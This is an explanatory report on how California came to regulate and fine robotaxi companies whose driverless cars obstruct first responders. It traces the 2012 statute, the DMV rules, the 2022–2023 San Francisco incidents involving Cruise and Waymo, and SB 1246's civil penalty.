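# How California came to fine robotaxi companies for blocking first responders: the laws and DMV rules from 2012 to 2026

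## The fine, the regulators, and what the law asks of a human driver

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver inside. A company needs permission from two state agencies to run one in California. Since 2012 the Legislature and those agencies have also made rules on how these cars must operate around police, firefighters and ambulances. The latest is Senate Bill 1246 (SB 1246), by State Senator Dave Cortese, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. It lets a city or county sue when a robotaxi obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official has asked the company for a technician. The court may order the company to pay the city or county that sued up to $10,000 per car.

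The California Legislature created the fine, which most people heard of in early October. It is in section 38806 of the Vehicle Code, and GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the final text. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cannot change the amount and has no part in imposing the fine. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) called it a "new rule", but in this field a rule usually means a regulation, which an agency writes under powers that a statute gives it. The two are easy to confuse because the DMV also approved new regulations on autonomous vehicles in April 2026.

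The other is when it starts. Most California bills take effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs them, but this one sets its own date, July 1, 2028. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) had the year in its headline on October 2. No city can ask a court for this penalty during the 21 months after the signing.

*New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary from San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), could mislead readers about the fine. It gives the $10,000 figure and then adds that cities and counties "can also take legal action", as if the two were separate. Under section 38806, legal action is the only way to impose the fine, so police can't issue it as a roadside ticket.

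### The car, its manufacturer and the people who stand in for a driver

The Vehicle Code uses the term "autonomous vehicle", which covers more than robotaxis. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis written for a hearing on the bill, traces the definition to a scale published by SAE International, the engineers' standards body. A vehicle qualifies if its equipment reaches Level 3, 4 or 5. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, it drives itself within set limits without needing a person to take over, and at Level 5 it does so without those limits. A car that drives with nobody in the front seat is therefore at Level 4 or above.

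The state imposes its duties on the "manufacturer" of an autonomous vehicle. The term covers both a company that builds a car with self-driving technology already in it and one that buys a finished car from another company and installs the technology.

Driverless cars still need people to support them, and SB 1246 defines three such jobs. A remote assistant works away from the car and gives it information or a new goal, for instance when it meets a situation it cannot handle, but does not steer it. A remote driver also works away from the car, but steers, brakes and accelerates it in real time. A local incident technician goes to the scene for the company and can move the car by hand or have it towed.

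"First responder" means law enforcement, fire department and emergency medical personnel. "Emergency response official" also includes dispatchers and, for SB 1246's new duties, traffic and parking enforcement staff, so a parking officer will be able to trigger the 30-minute deadline. An "emergency" is a sudden, unexpected occurrence that requires immediate action to prevent or limit harm to life, health, property or essential public services.

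### Two agencies, two permits

The DMV decides whether an autonomous vehicle may be on the road. Section 38750 of the Vehicle Code bars a manufacturer from operating such vehicles outside testing until the DMV has approved its application, and that approval is the deployment permit. The section also requires the DMV to approve an application once it finds that the company has met the regulations and shown that its vehicles are safe on public roads.

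Under the April 2026 regulations, a manufacturer must test its vehicles first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy them, Fredly reported in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). For ordinary cars, each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing.

According to slides by SFMTA, the agency that runs San Francisco's streets and transit, a permit to drive without a person on board applies only in a designated area and under conditions that the operator identifies. These limits are called the operational design domain, and they define the roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather in which the car may drive itself. A company has to go back to the DMV to add a new city or a new kind of road.

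The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates robotaxi companies that carry passengers. State law treats anyone who transports people by motor vehicle for compensation as a "charter-party carrier", a category that long predates robotaxis, and gives the CPUC power to supervise these carriers. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* page describes how the commission brought driverless cars under this system. In May 2018 it authorized pilot programs that let companies give free rides in test vehicles. In November 2020 it added deployment programs that let companies charge for rides. Applicants for driverless service must submit a plan for protecting passengers and hold the matching DMV permit.

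A company needs the DMV's permission before it can get the CPUC's. With only the DMV's, it can run its cars but cannot sell rides in them. In the summer of 2026, three companies held a DMV deployment permit, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, and the CPUC had authorized only one of them to run a commercial service.

A company's name for its service does not determine which set of rules applies. CPUC official Pat Tsen explained on The Rideshare Guy's podcast *The Driverless Digest* why the commission did not count Tesla's "robotaxi" service in California as an autonomous vehicle service.

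Neither permit comes from a city, although cities own the streets and fire engines and employ most of the police officers. In 2024 Cortese tried to change that with SB 915, which would have required local authorization for robotaxi service, but the bill died in an Assembly committee. In SB 1246 the Legislature acknowledged part of the problem, finding that the DMV and the CPUC have specific mandates and that neither agency is responsible for weighing all the public interests that autonomous vehicles affect.

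### Permits, citations, penalties and guidelines

California has used four legal tools on robotaxi companies, and they differ mainly in who can pick them up.

A company must meet permit conditions to get or keep its permit, and the agency that issues the permit enforces them. Section 38751, for example, bars the DMV from renewing or reinstating a permit, or expanding the operational design domain, unless the manufacturer certifies that it meets its duties to emergency officials. The threat is strong because a company cannot operate without a permit, but it is clumsy because an agency will hesitate to ground a fleet over one blocked street. A fire chief can only complain to the agency and wait. Section 38751 also relies on the manufacturer's own certification as evidence of compliance.

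A traffic citation, by contrast, is small and quick, and any police officer can write one. The driver can pay it or contest it in court. Judicial Council of California's *Uniform Bail and Penalty Schedules* (2025) explains that a driver may forfeit bail, the sum set for the offense, and that for certain offenses the forfeiture counts as a conviction with no further hearing. The sum is larger than the fine in the code because the state and county add assessments. Yolo Superior Court's *Traffic Infraction Bail and Penalty Schedule* lists a base fine of $85 for violating section 2818, which forbids driving through a line of flares or cones set out by public safety personnel. Penalty assessments and a surcharge bring the total to $363, two court fees bring it to $438, and the driver gets a point on the license. The nearest equivalent for a car with no driver is the notice of noncompliance, which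 an officer addresses to the manufacturer and which has no fixed fine.

SB 1246 uses a civil penalty, which is money that a judge orders a defendant to pay at the end of a lawsuit. A city attorney or county counsel files the case, and the judge decides whether to impose a penalty and how much, up to the cap. A violation is not a crime, so nobody faces jail, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). The bill has treated violations as noncriminal since at least its March 2026 version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) shows.

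The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance pointed out that the Public Utilities Code already lets the Attorney General, a district attorney or a city attorney bring a case when someone breaks the law in connection with a charter-party carrier's rides. Breaking the carrier statute or a CPUC order is a misdemeanor, with a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, up to three months in jail, or both. The committee took this as evidence that "robust enforcement options already exist" for robotaxis. That seems too generous, because prosecutors can enforce only the duties the law imposes, and before SB 1246 no statute required a company to send a person to a stalled car at once when an official asked.

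An agency guideline is the mildest of the four. SB 1246 requires the DMV to adopt guidelines by July 1, 2028 on how soon a technician should reach the scene, based on factors such as traffic, location and fleet size. The statute sets no penalty for missing a guideline as such. A city suing over a slow response might well cite one in court as the standard for what was reasonable, but the statute itself sets the 30-minute threshold for the larger fine, and the DMV's guidelines won't change it.

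### What a human driver must do near an emergency

Human drivers' duty to yield to emergency vehicles is older than the state's robotaxi rules. Section 21806 of the Vehicle Code (Justia, *CA Veh Code § 21806*, 2024) applies when an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren sounding and a red light showing. Every other driver must yield, pull over immediately to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stay there until the emergency vehicle has passed, unless a traffic officer directs otherwise.

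Counsel Stack's *California § 42001.12* (2026) lists fines of $100 to $250 for a first conviction, $150 to $500 for a second within a year, and $250 to $500 for a third or later one within three years. There is no grace period, so a driver who holds up an ambulance for ten seconds has broken the section.

Drivers must also obey police. Section 2800 makes it illegal to willfully refuse or fail to follow a uniformed officer's lawful order or signal while the officer is carrying out duties under the Vehicle Code (FindLaw, 2025). This is the most serious of the driver's duties described here. According to the law firm Shouse Law, a violation is a misdemeanor punishable by up to six months in county jail.

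Two more sections protect the fire scene, and neither has changed since 1959. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21707* bars motor vehicles from the block where a fire department is handling an emergency. If the nearest intersection is more than 300 feet away, the ban applies only within 300 feet of the scene. Police or firefighters can let a vehicle through, and the ban lasts until the fire official in charge indicates that the emergency is over. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21708* prohibits a person from driving over or damaging a fire hose, unless the hose has a suitable cover for vehicles to cross.

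### Where the code assumes someone in the seat

Of these duties, the ban on entering the block around a fire applies most easily to a robotaxi, because section 21707 restricts where a "motor vehicle" may be operated, regardless of who or what is driving. The hose section begins "No person shall drive". That wording could cover a robotaxi company, because the Vehicle Code defines "person" to include a corporation, but it is less clear whether a company "drives" a car that its software steers.

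Section 21806 requires "the driver" to pull right and stop. A robotaxi's software can do this, but if it fails to, an officer at the scene has nobody to cite. There is also no license to receive the point that a human driver would get for driving through a cone line.

The duty to obey orders depends on a person more than the others do, because someone must understand an order to willfully refuse it. A car whose software does not recognize a police officer's hand signal has not refused anything in the usual sense, and no court can jail it. Section 2800 might apply to a remote assistant who hears the order through the car's speaker and ignores it, but that would not help an officer whose signal never reached a human being.

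The plainest case is Section 22514 in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), which forbids stopping within 15 feet of a fire hydrant. It makes an exception for a car attended by a licensed driver "who is seated in the front seat" and can move the car immediately, so an empty robotaxi can never qualify.

There is a practical side to this that the section numbers hide. The yielding rule asks a driver to stop, and a robotaxi is good at stopping. Trouble comes when it has stopped and the firefighters need it somewhere else. With an ordinary car they shout at the driver, who backs up. The person in the seat is the one who takes the order and also the one who carries it out, and the older sections take both for granted. In its findings for SB 1246 the Legislature asked for a substitute, a way for officials "to reach a qualified human in real time". California arrived at that substitute,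 and at a penalty for failing to provide it, by these steps:

- **2012:** The Legislature passes the first statute on autonomous vehicles.
- **2018:** The DMV's rules open public roads to cars with no driver inside.
- **October 2023:** The DMV suspends the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company operating in San Francisco.
- **2024:** Assembly Bill 1777 sets duties toward emergency officials, with effect from July 1, 2026, and creates the notice of noncompliance.
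- **April 28, 2026:** The DMV approves its new regulations.
- **September 30, 2026:** Governor Newsom signs SB 1246.
- **July 1, 2028:** SB 1246 becomes operative, and cities and counties can begin to seek the fine.

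## The 2012 statute and the 2018 rules for cars without drivers

Before 2012, California had no law against self-driving cars and no rules written for them, and Google was already testing its own on public roads. State Senator Alex Padilla introduced Senate Bill 1298 (SB 1298) in February 2012. The Senate approved it 33 to 0 in a final vote on August 29, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012), and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on September 25. Automotive Fleet (2012) reported that the signing took place at Google's headquarters in Mountain View. By then, Google's fleet had covered hundreds of thousands of miles.

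The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) opens with findings that state its purpose, which was to encourage the technology and avoid interrupting tests already under way while the state wrote safety rules. The bill does not mention fire scenes and contains no duty toward police, firefighters or ambulance crews. Apart from a mention of automatic emergency braking, the word "emergency" appears only in the description of what a test driver must be ready for. The bill mentions the California Highway Patrol (CHP), the state's road police, only as a body that the DMV should consult.

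### What section 38750 required

SB 1298 added section 38750 to the Vehicle Code, which gave companies two ways to operate autonomous cars on public roads. A company could test its cars with its own employees, contractors or other people it had designated. A licensed driver had to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be able to take over immediately, and the company needed $5 million in insurance or an equivalent. For any other use, the company had to apply to the DMV and wait for approval.

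The application rested on certifications, which are a company's formal statements about its own product. Subdivision (c)(1) lists what the manufacturer had to certify about the technology:

- **(A)** The car has a mechanism to engage and disengage the technology that is "easily accessible to the operator".
- **(B)** An indicator inside the cabin shows when the technology is on.
- **(C)** The car alerts the operator if the technology fails, and can come to a complete stop if the operator does not or cannot take control.
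- **(D)** The operator can take control in several ways, including with the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel, and the car signals that the technology is off.
- **(E) and (F)** The technology meets federal safety standards and does not disable anything that those standards require.
- **(G)** A recorder keeps the sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision.

The manufacturer also had to certify that it had tested the technology on public roads and would maintain its $5 million in financial coverage.

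Later emergency duties build on (A) and (D), because anyone who wants to drive a stalled robotaxi out of the way must first switch off its software. But the drafters wrote both clauses for the operator, whom section 38750 defines as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is there, the person who causes the technology to engage. For an empty car, that may be an employee in an office miles away, who cannot press the brake pedal. Under a literal reading, a firefighter who climbed into the driver's seat would become the operator, though nothing in the bill suggests that anyone intended this. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) amended section 38750 and added sections 38751 to 38753.

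Clause (C) caused a different problem. It treats a complete stop as the safe outcome of a failure wherever the car stops, so an empty car that stops in front of a fire station satisfies the clause.

The Legislature left most of the hard questions to the DMV. Subdivision (d) ordered the department to adopt regulations on insurance and applications by January 1, 2015. These had to include any testing, equipment and performance standards the DMV thought necessary for the vehicles to operate safely "with or without the presence of a driver inside the vehicle". The DMV could also limit the number of vehicles, set new license requirements for operators, and make rules for suspending, revoking or denying an approval.

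The 2012 statute required the DMV to hold public hearings on any rule about driverless cars and to notify the Legislature when a company applied for approval. The DMV could add requirements or insist on a driver in the seat. An approval could not take effect until 180 days after the application. In October 2017, shortly before the driverless rules were ready, Senate Bill 145 removed that waiting period and instead barred the DMV from approving any application until 30 days after it had announced the new rules.

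SB 1298 did not create a fine or give cities a role in the approval. Five years later, the DMV relied on the law's omission of cities.

### The 2014 rules kept a driver in the seat

The DMV regulated testing first, in rules that took effect in September 2014. The test driver had to be either driving or watching the car closely enough to take over immediately. The driver also had to obey the Vehicle Code and local traffic rules, whether or not the software was driving. If a company ran a car with nobody in the driver's seat, the DMV could suspend its testing permit.

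Little changed for police officers and fire crews because test cars still had a licensed person behind the wheel who could take their orders.

The rules for cars without drivers took much longer. They took effect on April 2, 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. The DMV had missed the Legislature's deadline for rules on deployment by more than three years.

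### How the drafts changed

The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a draft dated September 30 of that year, already included a "law enforcement interaction plan," in which a company explained to police and other first responders how to deal with its cars in emergencies and traffic stops. Under the draft, the company had to write the plan in consultation with the police agencies affected and certify that it had done so. Within 10 days of getting its permit, it had to send the plan, free of charge, to the police and first responders near its operating area. The draft did not list what the plan should contain.

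People who commented on the early drafts, some at a workshop in October 2016, complained that they had too little guidance on the contents. The DMV asked law enforcement agencies what they needed and turned the answers into a list. It published its formal proposal on March 10, 2017, received 86 written comments, and heard 28 speakers at a hearing in Sacramento on April 25. It revised the text in October and again in November. The DMV recorded each stage, explained its changes, and answered the comments in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018).

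One of the two changes that helped first responders was a definition of the term, which the DMV added in October 2017. The definition covered fire and ambulance crews, which mattered because the plan's name mentioned only law enforcement. It left out dispatchers and the city staff who direct traffic or enforce parking.

The other change concerned the remote operator, a person outside the car who engages and monitors it. Commenters had asked that this person be immediately available to talk to police after a collision, and that a live person be available around the clock to give them technical help. The DMV responded by requiring that a remote operator be available whenever the vehicle was operating. This was the most useful change for first responders to come out of the 2017 comments. In the same passage, the department dropped a requirement that the plan explain how to check that the remote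 operator was a licensed driver.

Other revisions favored the companies. They no longer had to write the plan with local police or send it to each agency. Remote operators no longer had to complete the company's course for test drivers, only training "sufficient" for their duties.

The *Final Statement of Reasons* also lists the carmakers, insurers, technology companies, trade associations and city transport departments that wrote in or spoke in the spring of 2017. The list includes no fire or police departments. The DMV consulted the CHP and other law enforcement agencies directly about the plan, but its account of the plan's contents mentions no similar talks with firefighters.

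### What the interaction plan had to contain

The final text, the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), sets out the plan in section 227.38(e) of the regulations. A manufacturer that wanted to test without a driver had to cover at least these items:

- **(A)** How to communicate with a remote operator, who had to be available whenever the vehicle was in operation, including a telephone number for the manufacturer.
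- **(B)** Where in the vehicle to find the owner's details, the registration and proof of insurance after a collision or traffic violation.
- **(C)** How to remove the vehicle safely from the roadway.
- **(D)** How to recognize whether the vehicle was in autonomous mode and, "if possible", how to disengage that mode safely.
- **(E)** How to make sure that the autonomous mode was really off.
- **(F)** How to handle electric and hybrid vehicles safely, where this applied.
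- **(G)** The vehicle's operational design domain.
- **(H)** Anything else the manufacturer thought necessary about hazards or risks to public safety.

Items (A), (C), (D) and (E) are the ones that matter at a fire. A crew that knows the plan can call someone, confirm that the car will not drive off by itself, and move it. The words "if possible" in (D) weaken this a good deal, because a company that had built no way for a stranger to turn off the software could leave that instruction out of its plan and still comply.

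Some commenters called the list too rigid and prescriptive. The DMV replied that earlier commenters had complained of too little guidance, and that police agencies considered these items necessary. Other commenters wanted more requirements, including immediate access for local police to a car's recorded data. The DMV answered that section 9951 of the Vehicle Code already limits access to the owner, with exceptions such as a court order, and that a regulation cannot change a statute.

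Another proposal would have required the owner or manufacturer to release a city from liability if the city had to move the car to clear the road. The DMV rejected this because the commenter had cited no legal authority for it. The plan had to explain how to remove the car, but a fire captain still could not be sure who would pay if the crew damaged it.

### Who received the plan, and how often it changed

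The DMV got a copy of the plan with the application. Within 10 days of approval, the company had to email the plan to the CHP. Police, fire departments and ambulance services near the test area got only the address of a website where they could read it.

Commenters objected that collisions and breakdowns happen on local streets and asked that companies also submit the plan and its updates to local police. The DMV considered the web address enough. Transport officials from Los Angeles, San Jose, Oakland and San Francisco called the plan's contents and distribution inadequate. The DMV replied that the website was a common and convenient way to distribute information and cited its consultation with the CHP.

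Posting the plan on a website lets everyone read the same current version, but fire departments have to find each company's plan and train their crews on it. The 2018 rules did not require companies to train anyone outside their own staff or to check that any firefighter had opened the plan.

The manufacturer had to review the plan regularly and update it when something changed, and at least once a year. Some commenters asked for quarterly updates, but the DMV refused because this could force companies to issue updates when nothing had changed.

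### The communication link and the remote operator

A driverless test car also needed a communication link that gave its remote operator the car's location and status. The link had to let the operator and any passengers talk to each other if a failure put people at risk or kept the car from working as intended. The company had to monitor the car and the link continuously and tell the DMV how it would do so. The DMV let companies choose the technology.

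In October 2017 San Francisco's transport agencies asked that local police also be able to use the link, which was meant for passengers. The DMV replied that no change was necessary because the interaction plan already had to explain how officers could reach the remote operator, including a telephone number. This met only part of the request, because an officer beside a stopped car would still have to know which company ran it, find the number and call, even though the car might already have equipment for talking to the same operator.

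*Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defined a remote operator as someone who held the right class of license, engaged and monitored the vehicle, and could communicate with its occupants. The company had to train its remote operators in the technology and in how to respond to emergencies and hazardous driving situations. The definition added that a remote operator "may also" be able to drive the car or bring it to a low-risk stop, but did not require this.

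Some commenters had asked the DMV to guarantee that a human could intervene, at least in the early years. Uber had asked it to confirm that a remote operator did not have to be able to drive the car. The DMV referred both to the same sentence, which used the word "may" and so made remote driving optional, as Uber wanted. An officer who called might therefore reach someone who could see that the car was blocking an ambulance but could not move it.

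### Weaker wording for paid service

All of this applied to testing, when companies could not charge for rides. Paid service required a deployment permit, and section 228.06 set its terms.

These rules were stricter in some respects. The manufacturer had to certify that its technology was designed to detect and respond to road situations in compliance with the Vehicle Code and local regulations, except when breaking a rule would enhance safety. That presumably includes the duty to pull over for a siren. The manufacturer also had to describe how the car would stop safely after a failure, including by moving a safe distance from the travel lanes "to the extent practicable". The 2012 statute had required only that the car be able to stop. But the new requirement was still only to describe the design in advance, and it did not oblige the company to clear a street in any particular incident.

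The deployment rules were looser about the remote operator. They required a link between the vehicle and "the remote operator, if any". San Francisco asked the DMV to strike "if any", arguing that passengers in a failed car need someone to talk to. The DMV declined to respond, saying the comment did not concern text it had just changed. It had explained in answer to an earlier question that some deployments might have no remote operator.

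The words "if any" were hard to reconcile with the interaction plan, which companies also had to file for deployment and which had to explain how to reach a remote operator who was always available. The deployment section also contains a cross-reference error. It refers to a plan that meets the requirements of section 227.38(f), but after the November 2017 renumbering, subdivision (f) covered the training of remote operators and the plan was in subdivision (e). This error is easier to resolve than "if any" because the intended meaning is clear enough, and a company could hardly have used it to avoid filing a plan.

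### What cities asked for

The 2016 draft would have required a company to test in cooperation with local authorities and to point to an ordinance or resolution that specified where in the city its cars could operate. By March 2017 the DMV had reduced this to a requirement to coordinate with local authorities. Companies objected that there were hundreds of these authorities and that the rule did not explain what coordination meant.

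In the final version, the company only had to notify the city or county in writing. The notice covered the operational design domain, the roads, the starting date, the days and times of testing, the number and types of vehicles, and a contact person. Cities complained that they could not refuse. Several city transport departments asked for at least a week's notice and a step for the city to confirm that it did not object to the time and place. John Simpson of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog argued that cities should be able to refuse permission before companies used their roads as "private laboratories".

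The DMV gave nearly the same answer each time. It said that Section 38750 makes operation depend on the approval of "the department", which the statute defines as the DMV, and does not authorize a local approval process. This reading of the statute is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with the department's draft from a year earlier, which had required a local ordinance under the same law.

The DMV's deployment rules did not require companies to notify local governments before they started a commercial service, although cities would get advance notice of even a handful of test cars.

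### No deadline for an answer, and one heavy sanction

The 2018 rules required companies to give first responders information and a telephone number, but set no time limit for answering calls. "Available at all times" meant that a company had to have somebody on shift, so it could argue that it had complied even while a dispatcher waited on hold. The rules also did not require the company to follow an officer's instructions, keep its other cars away from a fire, or send a person to a car that would not move.

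The DMV also had few ways to learn about such cases. During testing, companies had to report collisions within 10 days and disengagements of the self-driving technology once a year. The California State Assembly pointed out that neither requirement applied to vehicles in commercial service. If a robotaxi blocked a fire engine without hitting it, the company did not have to report it to the DMV.

Suppose the DMV heard about it anyway. Under the 2018 regulations the only action it could take against a company that broke its rules was to suspend or revoke the permit, according to the same background paper. The conditions differed between the two kinds of permit:

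| | Driverless testing permit | Deployment permit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two years, renewable | No end date |
| Usual notice before suspension or revocation | 15 days | 30 days |
| Main grounds | Breaking the statute or rules, driving outside the approved domain, or conduct that makes testing an unreasonable risk to the public | Lapsed insurance, misleading information in the application, unreported changes, or breaking the deployment rules |
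| Immediate action | When the safety of people on the road requires it | Suspension for specific reasons, including misrepresented safety information, an open federal recall, or a DMV finding that the vehicles' performance makes them unsafe |

After a suspension, the company had to stop operating the affected cars autonomously until the DMV verified that it had fixed the problem. If the DMV suspended a deployment permit with immediate effect, the company had five days to ask for a hearing. The DMV then had to hold the hearing within 21 days, but the suspension stayed in force in the meantime.

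None of these grounds refers to emergency scenes. A company complied with the rules on first responders if it filed a complete plan, kept it up to date and staffed its phone line, even if one of its cars then blocked an ambulance for an hour. To act on the blockage, the DMV would have had to find that the company's testing posed an unreasonable risk or that its vehicles were unsafe.

Commenters disagreed about how far these powers should go. Shane Gusman, of the firm Broad & Gusman, wanted temporary suspensions when accidents reached an unacceptable rate, and for an initial period after any accident during testing. The DMV answered that some collisions are not the autonomous vehicle's fault. Companies thought the "unreasonable risk" ground gave the department too much discretion. The DMV replied that carmakers knew the phrase well, because the federal road safety agency uses it as the basis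 for ordering recalls. One commenter disputed that the DMV could require a permit, a word that SB 1298 does not use for the DMV's approval. The department replied that it already licensed vehicle manufacturers in much the same way.

None of the comments summarized in the *Final Statement of Reasons* proposed a fine. Commenters in 2017 argued about how readily the DMV should take away a permit, and nobody seems to have asked what it would do about conduct too minor to justify taking one away.

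The DMV rarely used this power. The California State Assembly reported that the DMV had acted against two manufacturers by June 2026. The first was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The DMV took away the company's permit, and by late 2022 had let it return on condition that a safety driver sat in the car. The second was Cruise, in October 2023.

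## San Francisco's blocked streets and the Cruise suspension, 2022 to 2023

In June 2022 the CPUC gave Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, permission to sell rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. Cruise could use 30 cars in a limited part of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. On April 5 a Cruise car had already obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to a three-alarm fire by stopping in a travel lane. In late May, managers at the city's Department of Emergency Management had begun to notice 911 calls about driverless cars that had stopped in the road and stayed there.

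Neither state agency required companies to report these stops, so the calls became the city's main evidence. By January 2023, Cruise had applied to the CPUC to sell driverless rides throughout the city at any hour, starting with 100 cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had applied to start paid driverless service on much the same terms.

### The January 2023 letters

The city set out its evidence in SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), which the SFCTA and the Mayor's Office on Disability also signed. Between May 29 and December 31, 2022, the city counted 92 separate incidents of unplanned stops that blocked a travel lane, most of them involving Cruise. The stops lasted from a few minutes to hours, and in 15 percent of cases several Cruise cars stalled together. The count included stops where the software halted the car as a precaution and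 those where the company had to send someone to retrieve it, but excluded cars parked at a curb or on private property.

The location of the incidents mattered as much as their number, because about 88 percent were on streets with buses, trams or light rail. On September 23, 2022, just after 9 p.m., five Cruise cars stalled on Mission Street near 29th Street. Two were in the bus lane, two were in the lane beside it, and one was across the double yellow line in the oncoming lane. A bus with 45 riders could not get around them and was delayed by at least 13 minutes.

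A week later, a Cruise car nearly hit a light rail train at Carl and Cole streets and stopped across both tracks. It stayed there for about seven minutes while 140 riders waited on the train. SFMTA said a human driver who made the same mistake would probably have backed up.

The city sent a milder letter about Waymo two days before the one about Cruise. In SFMTA's *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023), the agencies wrote that they did not oppose paid service by Waymo. They wanted the CPUC to approve it in stages, and they asked for the same with Cruise. The companies would first have to stay out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, add cars in steps such as 100, 200 and 400, and publish the place and length of every unplanned stop. The California State Assembly later described the Waymo letter, not quite accurately, as a request to reject the company's application.

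### What firefighters wrote down

The San Francisco Fire Department kept its own record on "Unusual Occurrence" forms. On June 12, 2022, a Cruise car ran over a hose that a crew was using at a fire. Running over a hose in use can seriously injure firefighters, and the next day someone at the department wrote in the log, "These things are going to hurt someone."

In January 2023, a Cruise car rolled toward the hoses at a fire on Hayes Street. A firefighter shouted at it and banged on the hood. "After warning car twice, I smashed the window and the vehicle stopped," he wrote in a report published by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Mission Local dates this to January 22, but the city gave January 21 in one filing and January 23 in another. On January 24, a crew was putting out a sidewalk fire, also on Hayes Street, with its engine parked in the middle of the road and its emergency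 lights on, when a Cruise car drove up fast and stopped between the engine and the crew.

In March, after a windstorm, two Cruise cars drove through warning tape at Clay and Leavenworth streets, and one got caught in fallen power lines. On April 25, a Waymo car blocked a fire truck's path in the Glen Park neighborhood, according to SFMTA's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Waymo* (2023).

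By the end of May the city had 18 such reports from the fire department. By August 9, the day before the CPUC's vote, it had about 55, Mission Local (2023) reported. In June the department had dropped the word "unusual" from the form's name and retitled it "Autonomous Vehicle Incident".

Complaints of all kinds from the public, city staff and the media rose as well. These are the monthly counts for 2023 from SFMTA's *San Francisco’s Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise* (2023):

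| Month | Cruise | Waymo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| February | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| March | 59 | 34 | 93 |
| April | 57 | 30 | 87 |

By August the city's total since driverless service began was almost 600.

### What the counts could not show

These complaint counts could have risen because the cars got worse, because there were more cars, or because more people had learned to complain, and the city could not tell which. Sixty-two percent of the Cruise incidents it had logged happened between 7 p.m. and midnight. SFMTA said it did not know whether the cars had trouble in the dark, paid rides caused the problem, or Cruise simply had most of its cars out during those hours. The companies had asked the CPUC to keep much of their operating data confidential, including the mileage that would have helped settle the question.

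The public mileage figures were confusing. SFCTA (2023) told city supervisors that driverless cars had covered 7 million miles in San Francisco in 2022. That figure almost certainly includes miles driven with a safety driver, because Cruise reported only about 373,000 miles of driverless testing for June to November of that year.

The city probably missed many stops too, since most people who drive around a stalled car late at night don't call 911. Cruise counted 177 times that its staff had to retrieve a car between January 1 and July 18, 2023, including 26 when a passenger was inside.

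*Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?*, published in Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, made the best case for the companies on the fire reports. It compared about 60 reports from 2023 with more than 4 million miles of driving by the two companies, or about one report per 67,000 miles. An average American, who drives about 13,500 miles a year, would take five years to cover that distance. This gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't show that the cars did better than people, because the city had no matching count of human drivers who got in the way of fire crews.

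Some incidents were disputed. In one, Cruise cars stalled at an emergency scene, one of them for more than six minutes. Understanding AI did not determine whether they had delayed a return to the hospital, but it described stalled cars at such a scene as clearly unhelpful.

The companies' main defense was their crash record. When the CPUC postponed its vote earlier in the summer, Cruise told ABC7 News (*CPUC delays vote on expanding autonomous cars in San Francisco*) that autonomous vehicles had "a strong safety record", and Waymo called each day of delay critical for road safety. The CPUC's staff largely accepted this defense, noting that Cruise had reported only five collisions under its deployment permit since June 2022, none with injuries.

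The SFCTA's analysts replied that this permit covered at most a tenth of Cruise's driving. Across all of Cruise's permits, they found four crashes with injuries in about 790,000 miles from June to November 2022. That is 506 such crashes per 100 million miles, compared with a national average of 80 injuries over the same distance.

The CPUC rejected the comparison. It noted that a safety driver was in the car in three of the four crashes, and that in three the other vehicle hit the Cruise car from behind. It also objected to the small sample, and to comparing San Francisco's streets with a national average that covers every type of road. The objection about road types is stronger than the one about sample size. The usual 95 percent range for a count of four is about one to ten crashes, or roughly 140 to 1,300 per 100 million miles, and even the low end is above the national average of 80.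 Neither side's figures measured how often a car delayed a fire engine without hitting it.

### The CPUC vote of August 10, 2023

Three days before the vote, the CPUC called the companies and the city's first responders to a public meeting on emergency scenes. In *CPUC Status Conference* (2023), Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson, her deputy for operations, Darius Luttropp, and colleagues argued for the city that a fire can double in size in a minute, so a car in the way must respond immediately to a firefighter's direction.

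Their more practical complaint was about how long it took to reach someone who could help. A human driver reacts to eye contact or a wave. With a robotaxi, a firefighter or traffic officer might have to go through customer service and a remote adviser, then wait for field staff. An officer directing traffic at a busy intersection can't safely leave to talk to a company about one car. When the city reviewed sample incidents with Cruise and Waymo, both companies attributed some of the problems to mistakes by their own remote advisers.

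The city wanted the companies to keep cars out of emergency areas sooner, make the software better at recognizing caution tape, cones and wires, and make it easier for first responders to communicate with them. It also found the companies' training a burden, because each company ran its own course and no course covered the current problems.

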